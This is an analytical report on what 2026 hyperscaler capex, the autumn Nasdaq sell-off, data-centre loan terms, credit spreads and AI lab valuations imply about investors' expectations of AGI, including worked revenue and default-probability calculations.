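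In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined full-year guidance is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

Forecasts for 2027 are much higher. In November the data company FactSet expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 58% to about $1.4 trillion, CFi.CN reports. That forecast must cover more than the four companies, since it implies about $890 billion for 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* describes a forecast for nine companies, four of them Chinese. But in July UBS expected growth to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

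Some of these businesses now spend more cash than they generate. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. In the third quarter, Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion and its capex was about $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was roughly −$2.1 billion, down from about $10.6 billion a year earlier. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald and the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

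| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Capex guidance for 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | $220bn | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn | Does not report a cloud business |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | $170bn | 48% |

Some of these differences had causes other than AI. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine, and Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. But the rating agency S&P Global expects six large companies, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

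A company can have negative free cash flow while making a good investment, because it pays for a data centre up front and collects revenue from it over many years. Sceptics dispute how much revenue the data centres will bring in.

### How the warnings of 2024 have fared

David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, published a widely quoted estimate in June 2024 called *AI's $600B Question*. It had three steps:

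1. Nvidia was on course to sell data-centre chips worth $150 billion a year.
2. Chips are about half the cost of a data centre, and the rest goes on buildings, power and other equipment. That makes $300 billion.
3. The businesses that rent the computing power also need to make money, so Cahn assumed that half their revenue would be left after paying for it. They would therefore need $600 billion in revenue.

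Cahn then subtracted a generous guess at AI's existing revenue, which left a gap of about $500 billion. OpenAI, the start-up with the most AI revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

OpenAI's revenue has since grown about fifteenfold. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. But spending has grown too. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, or $326 billion a year at that rate. By Cahn's method, the required revenue would be $1.3 trillion, which is $700 billion more than in 2024, while OpenAI has added about $47 billion.

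Cahn's method requires one year's revenue to cover one year's spending, which is a harsh test if the equipment lasts six years. Cahn also expected AI to create a lot of value, and thought founders and customers would benefit even if some investors lost money.

Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* the same month. In it, Jim Covello, then the bank's head of global equity research, argued that companies were about to spend $1 trillion on a technology that could not solve problems complex enough to justify the cost. He said the early internet had replaced expensive ways of doing business with cheap ones, but AI often cost more than the people it was meant to replace. He doubted that its cost would fall far enough to change this.

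Doubts about AI's abilities have held up poorly, since AI now writes software and proves major theorems. Doubts about its price have held up little better. *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026) cites a Bloomberg comparison in which a task that cost $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost 3 cents with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

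Covello was more accurate about the benefits to customers. Cassidy reports that recent surveys, including one by the research company Gartner, still find surprisingly little profit from companies' AI investments. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend $1 trillion over several years, but FactSet now forecasts more than that for 2027 alone.

### How much revenue the equipment needs

Suppose companies buy $1 trillion of equipment and want to earn 10% a year on it. If the equipment is worthless at the end of its life, each year's income must cover the return and repay part of the cost. The income needed each year is:

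cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the equipment's life in years. With a life of three years, the answer is $402 billion a year. The required 10% return raises the $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion by the end of the first year, and the first payment of $402 billion reduces that to $698 billion. Two more payments of the same size bring it to zero.

The companies must have $402 billion left after paying running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the companies need $402 billion ÷ 0.6 = $670 billion in revenue.

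| Life of the equipment | Yearly income after running costs | Yearly revenue | Share covered by OpenAI's $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $402bn | $670bn | 7% |
| Six years | $230bn | $383bn | 13% |

Even if Anthropic earned twice as much as OpenAI, the two labs together would cover only 22% of the revenue needed if the equipment lasts three years, or 39% if it lasts six. The shortfall would grow if companies kept buying. After six years of spending $1 trillion a year on six-year equipment, they would have six batches in use and would need about $2.3 trillion in yearly revenue. The UBS forecast of $3.1 trillion in AI revenue for 2030 would cover that, but Mark Zandi's $660 billion would cover less than a third of it.

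But the laboratories' revenue is only part of what the equipment earns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing power to thousands of other businesses, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising. By Yicai's figures, the three cloud businesses earned about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That is about two-fifths of what $1 trillion of equipment that lasts six years would need to earn each year, and the three companies spent well under $1 trillion over that year. The sceptics' case therefore looks weaker for the cloud companies than for the laboratories.

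JPMorgan made a similar estimate in November 2025. Its analysts calculated that the industry would need about $650 billion in yearly revenue, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the roughly $5 trillion of investment they expected by 2030. They compared this to an extra $35 a month from every iPhone user. The 10% return would take $500 billion of the revenue each year, leaving only $150 billion for running costs and new chips. The estimate therefore seems too low, unless much of the investment goes into buildings and power lines that last for decades.

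### Chips, circular deals and cheap models

Investors also argue about how long the equipment will stay useful. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large technology companies in November 2025 of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

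Companies charge the cost of equipment against profit in yearly instalments, called depreciation. For $1 trillion of equipment, the yearly charge is $167 billion if the equipment is assumed to last six years and $333 billion if it is assumed to last three. A company that assumes six years when its chips last only three will report too much profit at first and have to record a large loss later.

Old chips may stay useful for longer than Burry thinks, because a chip that is too slow to train the newest model can still run older ones for customers. CoreWeave's chief executive said at the time that new customers had taken a batch of Nvidia chips introduced in 2022 at about 95% of the original price. Technology companies disagree about how long servers last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing quickly, while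 Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

Depreciation rules affect reported profit but not cash, since the company has already paid for the chips. That may be one reason investors watched free cash flow so closely in 2026.

Skeptics also complain that some AI companies are paying each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory, but no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. If outside customers arrive later, the chipmaker has helped a buyer grow. If they don't, it loses both the sales and the value of its stake.

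Cassidy cites the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI accounted for more than half, and perhaps 70%, of Microsoft's AI sales in its latest financial year. Some of the growth in cloud revenue therefore depends on whether OpenAI can keep raising money or start earning enough of its own.

Anyone can download and run an open model, and many of the best come from China. If these models give customers nearly the same quality for a hundredth of the price, OpenAI and Anthropic may have to cut their own prices, however capable their models become. The effect on data centre owners is less clear, because open models need chips too, and lower prices could increase the use of AI enough to fill the data centres anyway.

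### What each group of sceptics doubts

The sceptics make different predictions about AI, even when they agree that the shares are too expensive. One way to group them is by whether they could expect AGI in 2031 and still hold their view of the spending.

| What the investor doubts | Typical argument | Could the investor expect AGI in 2031? |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | AI cannot do complex enough work | No |
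| Demand | Companies use AI but gain little profit from it | Yes, if they expect slow adoption |
| Who keeps the profit | Cheap rivals will force prices down | Yes, with most of the gains going to customers |
| Timing | Revenue will come after the chips wear out | Yes, because chips bought in 2026 may be useless by then |

Of the reasons for thinking the AI spending will not pay, only doubt about the technology is a view on AGI itself. Covello expressed this doubt in 2024, but few investors gave it as a reason for selling in 2026.

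Of the reasons for thinking the spending will not pay, doubt about demand comes closest to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. Employers would be eager to buy AI that could do nearly all office work for less than a salary, so an investor who expects weak demand for the next ten years probably doesn't expect AGI soon. But one who expects it only until 2028 may just think that managers, lawyers and regulators move slowly.

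Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, greatly respected the technology but had doubts about the investments. In *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo from December 2025, he called the outlook for employment "terrifying" because of what AI might be able to do. He also warned that earlier booms had built useful things, such as railways, while ruining many of the people who paid for them. He advised investors to own some AI assets but not to bet everything on them.

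An investor who is right about everything else can still lose money if AI revenue arrives too late. In the three-year example, suppose AI revenue is $100 billion a year until 2029 and then jumps to $2 trillion. Chips bought in 2026 would earn their owner about 15% of the required income, and the higher revenue would go to whoever bought the next generation.

### Whether the spending proves that companies expect AGI

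Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that companies would not spend $700 billion in a year unless they expected AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal for forecasts because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". The companies do have better information than most outsiders, and they lose money if they are wrong.

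A company may have good reasons to build data centres even if it expects ordinary progress rather than AGI. Suppose a company has a search business worth $2 trillion and sees a 15% chance of losing it to a rival with a better chatbot. The expected loss is $300 billion, so spending $200 billion to remove that risk makes sense even if the data centres never earn anything. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

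Companies can also keep spending heavily after they have all begun to doubt that it will pay, because each fears it could lose business to the others if it cuts first. If all four halved their capex together, each might keep its customers and save a lot of money.

Signed orders are another reason to spend on AI. Microsoft's commercial customers have committed to pay it $677 billion in future, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Yicai. Microsoft only has to believe that they will pay. If OpenAI signed a contract because it expects AGI, Microsoft doesn't have to share that expectation, and may be thinking mostly about whether OpenAI can afford the bill.

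Meta's spending is probably better evidence of a belief about AGI, because Meta has few outside customers for its computing power. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes and has said that the company is trying to build superintelligence. In September 2025 he acknowledged that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but said that being too slow was the greater risk. However, AI also helps Meta sell more advertising, which can justify part of the spending, and Meta's revenue was 26% higher in the third quarter than a year before.

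A company would show stronger belief if it kept building without signed customers after its rivals had cut back. As of early December 2026, none of the four companies had announced a deliberate cutback, so this could not yet be tested. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction was due to late deliveries.

Capex reflects the beliefs of company executives, while the professional investors who own the shares may disagree. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter. The day after the results, its shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company listed. Investors were also disappointed by its advertising revenue, but a record share of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey thought companies were investing too much.

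### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, reached a record close of 31,224 on 6 October. It had fallen by more than 10% in both March and July that year and recovered each time, but the autumn fall was larger.

| Date | What happened | Reasons investors or reporters gave |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | The Nasdaq fell to nearly a one-month low | Rising interest rates and prices |
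| 29 October | Alphabet fell 12.6% | Negative cash flow and weak advertising sales |
| 2 November | The Nasdaq-100 closed 10.4% below its record | Doubts about whether data-centre borrowing would pay off |
| 20 November | It was down 20.2% at the day's low and 19.84% at the close | Worries about AI spending |
| 25 November | It fell 4.7% during the day, then recovered most of the loss | Inflation, tariffs and falling AI shares |
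| 4 December | The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37% | OpenAI's revenue, and trouble at Nvidia |

The first reports attributed the Nasdaq's fall to interest rates as much as to AI. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) describes fears that higher rates would make AI investments harder to justify. By November, investors were questioning the investments themselves. In MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said people had assumed that all the AI spending was worthwhile, and were now asking whether borrowers would earn enough to repay their debts. He added that many investors already owned so many technology shares that they had little cash left to buy more when prices fell.

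The Nasdaq 100 passed the 20% mark for a bear market only during the trading day, though many reports called the fall a bear market. Lange (2026), in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*, notes that the index finished 20 November just short of that mark. By 25 November, losses had reached more than $8.5 trillion, and six makers of chips and chip-making equipment accounted for over 60% of the index's fall, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

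Bloomberg's explanation included negative cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and November midterm election victories for candidates who opposed new data centres. Anthropic's stock market listing also disappointed investors who had hoped it would attract buyers to AI shares. After a strong first day, Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 issue price on 24 November.

Nvidia, which caused about 23% of the index's fall, had problems of its own. Its head, Jensen Huang, left and soon returned, and the shares jumped 31% on the Monday after his return was announced. While he was away, investors had to consider how a new leader would handle Nvidia's stakes in other companies and the financial guarantees it had given. Huang also faced questions from senators about advanced chips that had ended up in China. Investors can infer little about demand for AI from losses with these causes.

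The fall on 4 December was easier to connect to revenue. OpenAI's sales had barely changed in two months and were nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion a year. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 12% that day, while shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor and early backer of OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were selling AI shares in particular.

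The sell-off had partly reversed by then. The Nasdaq Composite was still about 7% higher on 4 December than on 20 November, based on closing levels from Xinhua and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

### Falling shares and advancing AI

AI made some of its most impressive advances while AI stocks were falling. On 6 October, the day the Nasdaq-100 closed at its record high, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 4 December, the day investors reacted to OpenAI's disappointing revenue, the company's researchers dated six papers in which one of its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according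 to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

AI was also getting better at research with more commercial value. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Two days after the post appeared, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record.

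The simplest explanation for the contrast is that proofs bring in very little money, because few customers will pay for them and the models that found some of these results were not yet on sale. An investor who needs to know whether Alphabet will have positive cash flow in 2027 learns more from its advertising sales than from a proof.

Investors may also doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to most paid work. A computer can check a proof line by line, which gives AI a clear signal to learn from, but it cannot check a legal strategy or a plan to reorganise a hospital this way. An investor with this view could accept all the autumn's results and still think AGI is far away.

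Someone who expects AGI could have sold for other reasons, including higher interest rates, competition from cheap models or a need for cash. AI shares might also have fallen further without the advances, since the bad news about rates, elections and Nvidia arrived in the same weeks.

The contrast is therefore weak evidence about whether investors expect AGI, but it counts against the idea that changes in the odds of AGI were driving AI share prices that autumn. If they had been, two months of extraordinary results should have lifted the shares, or at least featured prominently in investors' explanations for their trades. Investors instead talked about cash flow, interest rates and OpenAI's sales.

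## What do lenders' terms show about AI expectations?

Lenders trust the largest technology companies to repay their debts and are much less sure about the smaller companies that build data centres. Loan terms show very little about what lenders expect from AGI, because a lender earns the same interest however rich AGI makes the borrower.

Suppose one investor buys $100 of a company's shares while another lends the company $100 for a year at 8%. If AI makes the shares worth ten times as much, the shareholder has $1,000 and the lender has $108. If the company goes bankrupt, the shareholder may lose everything and the lender may lose perhaps $60. The lender therefore cares mainly about the chance that the company fails.

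### From an interest rate to a chance of default

The credit spread is the extra yearly interest that a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length. To break even on average, a lender needs that extra interest to cover the expected loss:

spread ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

If the spread is 4% and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the implied chance of default is 4% ÷ 60%, or about 6.7% a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 29%. The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If lenders could seize collateral and lose only 30%, the same spread would imply a 13% yearly chance of default.

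The formula overstates the true chance of default because lenders want to do better than break even. Companies tend to default together in recessions, when lenders can least afford the losses, so lenders charge extra for that risk, as well as for bonds that are hard to sell quickly. Spreads can also widen just because companies are selling more bonds than investors have room for. Companies had borrowed more than $450 billion worldwide for AI in 2026 by late October, according to Wallstreetcn.

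The overstatement can be large, as it is for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. Investors can insure Oracle's debt by buying a credit default swap, which charges a yearly fee and compensates them if Oracle defaults. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that the fee for five-year insurance reached a record 3.85% of the insured debt a year on 4 December 2026. If a default would wipe out 60% of the debt's value, that fee implies a 6.4% chance of default each year. The rating agency S&P rates Oracle BBB-, its lowest investment-grade rating, and companies with that rating have historically defaulted at well below 1% a year.

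S&P may have been slow to downgrade Oracle. But some buyers of the insurance may also be using it to bet against OpenAI, whose debts are much harder to insure.

### What lenders can claim if AI disappoints

The largest AI borrowers pledge very different things to their lenders.

| Deal | Amount | Final repayment | Interest | What backs the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet century bond, February 2026 | £1bn | 2126 | 6.125% | Alphabet's general promise to pay |
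| Meta's Hyperion data centre, October 2025 | $27.3bn | 2049 | 6.58% | The campus, Meta's rent and a capped guarantee |
| CoreWeave loan, March 2026 | Up to $8.5bn | March 2032 | Benchmark + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | Chips and a customer contract |
| CoreWeave bond, June 2026 | $1.25bn | 2032 | 9.625% | CoreWeave's general promise to pay |
| CoreWeave loan, August 2026 | $2.6bn | September 2031 | Benchmark + 5.5 points | Chips, shorter contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |

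Hyperscalers mostly sell ordinary bonds, which they repay from the earnings of the whole company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* describes a sterling sale of five bonds, including a 100-year bond. If Alphabet's data centres earned nothing, its bondholders could still collect interest from Google's advertising revenue. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) put the bond's expected spread over British government bonds at just 1.2 percentage points.

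Meta used a more complicated arrangement for Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana. Meta (2025) set out the terms:

1. A joint venture owns the campus. Funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%.
2. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt to PIMCO and other bond investors.
3. Meta rents the whole campus for an initial four years and can then extend.
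4. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to make a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth.

The payment in the last step is a residual value guarantee. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders. Meta (2026) gives more detail about a similar guarantee, which Meta agreed to in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Its threshold starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta left while the threshold was $13 billion and the campus was worth $5 billion, Meta could owe up to $8 billion. The project's debt is $12.5 billion, slightly less than the starting threshold, so the lenders are relying much more on Meta than on the value of the campus.

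In *Study*, the blogger findvalue23 compares the 6.58% interest on Hyperion's debt with the 5.44% on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million in the first year. In return, Meta gets the right to leave early and keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, accepted that accounting but flagged it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). The deal is mild evidence that Meta has doubts about future demand, because a company certain it would need every data centre for twenty years would have less reason to pay for an exit.

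CoreWeave borrows against its chips. For the March loan, it put the chips and the customer contract into a separate company. If that company defaults, lenders can take its assets but have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer is Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. The rating agency Moody's therefore gave the loan an investment-grade rating, even though CoreWeave's own rating is below investment grade.

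The March loan also shows how private credit has entered the market. CoreWeave named Blackstone's credit and insurance arm as the anchor lender, alongside banks and other asset managers. Private credit firms lend money from insurers, pension funds and rich clients directly to companies. Most of these loans rarely trade, so outsiders may not find out that the lenders have become worried until the borrower needs a new loan.

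### Chip lifetimes and the 100-year bond

CoreWeave's chip-backed loans from 2026 all run for about five or six years. In May, CoreWeave said a 5.5-year loan was designed to match the useful life of the equipment. Hyperion's lenders can wait until 2049 because their money pays for buildings, power and cooling, which last much longer than chips. A borrower repaying a $100 loan in equal yearly payments would pay about $8.40 a year over Hyperion's 24 years. Over five years at 9%, the borrower would pay almost $26 a year.

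Lenders who make a six-year loan may be counting only on the customer's contract, so the loan's length does not prove that they expect the chips to last six years. The August loan is better evidence. CoreWeave (2026) said it would last about five years, while the contracts behind it averaged about three, and took this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia chips. If CoreWeave made equal yearly payments at 9%, it would still owe about $45 of every $100 borrowed when the average contract ended, so the lenders must expect customers to pay a decent price for three-year-old chips.

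Investors wanted extra compensation for the risk of lending to CoreWeave. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first offered them 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark, the rate for overnight loans backed by US government bonds, but the final rate was 5.5 points above it. CoreWeave must also keep the income available for debt payments to at least 1.35 times the payments due. At that minimum, income could fall by about a quarter and still cover them.

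Investors can buy Alphabet's 100-year bond even if they doubt that the company and the British courts will still be there in 2126, because the distant payments hardly affect the price. They placed £9.5 billion of orders for the £1 billion bond, according to City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. At a discount rate of 6.125%, each £100 that Alphabet is due to repay in 2126 is worth about 26 pence today. About 83% of the bond's value comes from interest due in the first thirty years, and only 5% from payments after the first fifty.

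The bond is stronger evidence about economic growth because its interest rate is fixed. If investors began to demand 12.25% on such bonds, its price would halve. The equation in Chow and colleagues' analysis gives a real interest rate of 31% if 30% growth were certain. At that rate, the bond would lose about four-fifths of its value even without inflation. Someone who confidently expected explosive growth would be foolish to buy it as an investment. However, pension funds and insurers often buy very long bonds to match payments they have promised decades ahead. If interest rates rose, the present cost of those promises would fall along with the bond's price, so these buyers may not have thought about growth at all.

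### Who pays if demand fails

CoreWeave's borrowing in late 2026 shows how much lenders value a strong customer. JRJ's *认购订单超100亿美元！* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised $4.35 billion in early December through another separate company, with a loan backed by chips that serve a Meta contract. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the six-year loan, and the interest rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark. A week earlier, Ehsan's *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026) pointed out that CoreWeave's own bondholders were demanding a far higher rate.

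Those bondholders held the June bond, which pays 9.625%. By 6 November its price had fallen so far that a new buyer would earn more than 16% a year if CoreWeave paid in full (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). Safe bonds yielded about 5%, so the spread was about 11 percentage points. Under the formula, that spread implies an 18% chance of default each year, or 64% over five years. Even if the true chance is half that, investors had serious doubts about CoreWeave's survival a month before they competed to lend against its chips. They presumably expected Meta to keep paying rent on those chips even if CoreWeave failed.

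Meta has taken on the risk of weak demand in other ways. According to a Meta filing for March 2026, the company must buy up to $14.72 billion of computing capacity over five years if a cloud provider cannot sell it to anyone else. The same filing lists about $183 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet started.

Lenders who rely on Meta in several deals are less diversified than they may look. The Hyperion and El Paso deals and CoreWeave's March and December loans total about $53 billion of debt, all of it dependent on Meta. An insurer that owned a piece of each could lose money on all four if Meta got into trouble.

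### Spreads in the autumn sell-off

Lenders treated borrowers very differently when AI shares fell. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) reports on a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds over the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Median rise in credit spread |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 percentage points |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points |
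| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points |
| Oracle | 1.78 points |

Oracle's position was weaker because its debts were much larger relative to the cash it earned. CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报* (2026) puts those debts at $125.3 billion, with another $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. It also says that management did not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of Oracle's 2028 financial year. Insurance on Oracle's debt cost about 1.3% a year in December 2025 and roughly three times as much a year later.

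CoreWeave's bonds fell hardest in mid-October. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, struggled to find a single cause, but noted that high inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3% on the worst day. By the end of that day, investors were buying government bonds again for safety. The rise in government yields can explain only part of the increase in CoreWeave's yield, which had gained more than five percentage points since June.

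Lenders had changed their minds about data centres before. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June. Similar debt had cost 10% the previous November. Within another five months the market had turned against such borrowers. These changes, like the swings in Bank of America's survey, were too fast to reflect views about AGI, and lenders mostly attributed them to revenue, interest rates, politics and the amount of new debt.

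### How rapid progress could hurt lenders

Lenders may charge a wide spread even if they are optimistic about AI, because technical progress could make their collateral less valuable. If a new chip did the same work for a quarter of the cost, customers would pay much less to rent old ones, and a lender could be left with chips that nobody wants. More efficient AI models could have a similar effect by letting customers do the same work with fewer chips. Companies might use so much more AI that the old chips stayed in use, but the lender has to consider both outcomes.

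Imagine two lenders who are each considering a loan to a data-centre company:

- One thinks AGI is impossible this decade and sees a 10% chance that demand collapses and the borrower defaults.
- The other sees only a 4% chance of that, but a 30% chance of a sudden leap in AI. In one leap out of five, the borrower's chips become obsolete and it defaults. The total chance is 4% + (30% × 20%) = 10%.

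Both lenders would ask for the same spread, even though one is a sceptic and the other thinks AGI may be close. An outsider could start to tell them apart by comparing their terms on different loans. A lender worried about obsolete chips would charge much more for five-year loans than for two-year ones, but would be fairly relaxed about lending against power lines and buildings. A lender worried about demand would avoid lending against the buildings too. Data-centre bonds suffered badly in the autumn while chipmakers' bonds did not, which fits worries about demand and borrowing better than worries about obsolete chips.

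Strong results can also make lenders nervous. According to Wallstreetcn, Travis King, head of US investment-grade corporate bonds at Voya Investment Management, warned that good news from technology companies might only mean more spending. Meta had just beaten analysts' forecasts when it disclosed that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Shareholders might welcome that ambition, but existing lenders would have to share Meta's income with many new ones and would get no extra interest.

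### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years and that about half might come from outside investors, mostly as debt. A fall in AI share prices could then cause losses on loans as well. Half of $5 trillion over five years is about $500 billion a year, and AI borrowers had already slightly exceeded that pace in the first ten months of 2026. John Lloyd, who runs credit investments at Janus Henderson, expected them to raise close to $1 trillion in 2027.

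Lloyd thought the market could absorb that much debt, though not smoothly. Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, was more confident and described demand for AI as close to "parabolic". CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff during the October sell-off that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company. Neither man is neutral, because Blackstone lends to data centres and CoreWeave borrows to build them. The average spread on American investment-grade bonds is better evidence that lenders were calm. It was 0.87 percentage points in late October, still below its ten-year average of about 1.09.

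Many fund managers already shared the central bankers' concern before the sell-off. Xu reports that in Bank of America's August survey, 38% named hyperscalers' AI spending as the most likely source of a systemic credit event, while 23% named private credit.

In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, at interest rates close to those that other companies paid. They thought these rates were hard to reconcile with the very high prices of AI shares, and that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

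Low spreads and high share prices can both be reasonable. A company worth $100 billion that owes $10 billion can sell new shares to repay its lenders, so a high share price makes the loan safer. But this protection weakens when lenders most need it. CoreWeave's shares fell by about half between June and August, and they lost another 15.5% on the October day when its bond yield passed 15%. Selling shares to repay debt therefore became far more expensive at the same time as new borrowing did.

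## What do the prices of AI labs imply about the odds of AGI?

The prices of AI labs are compatible with almost any odds of AGI. A $32 billion valuation for a lab with no product can imply a chance of success anywhere from 0.1% to 38%, depending on the assumptions. The lab could also succeed without building AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic are valued far higher, but fast revenue growth could justify their prices without AGI.

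Lab prices still seem like a promising place to look for evidence that investors believe in AGI. Venture investors don't have to copy an index, and they can wait about ten years for a result. A lab that sells nothing also has no advertising or cloud business to explain its price.

### Labs with little or nothing to sell

A pre-product lab is an AI company that has raised money at a high valuation before selling a significant product. Three of them raised $1 billion or more in the second half of 2026.

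| Lab | Latest funding | Valuation | Main investors | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $5bn, July 2026 | $32bn in April 2025 | Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia, Greenoaks | Superintelligence that is safe |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1bn, October 2026 | $6bn | Index, Lux | Training AI with less data and computing power |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn, December 2026 | Not disclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

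Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. It still had no product when Nvidia bought a stake, and it planned to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company had raised $7 billion and employed just over 50 people. Some of its investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. In late August, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, one of SSI's investors, said its first model was days away.

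Flapping Airplanes was founded in late 2025. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its valuation had quadrupled since January. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By December it had 43 staff, and more than 200 individuals had invested alongside the venture firms, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (HedgeCo Insights, 2026) describes its commercial plans as undefined.

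Other labs began in a similar way in 2025. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September to build AI that runs scientific experiments, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October, at an $8 billion valuation, to build open models.

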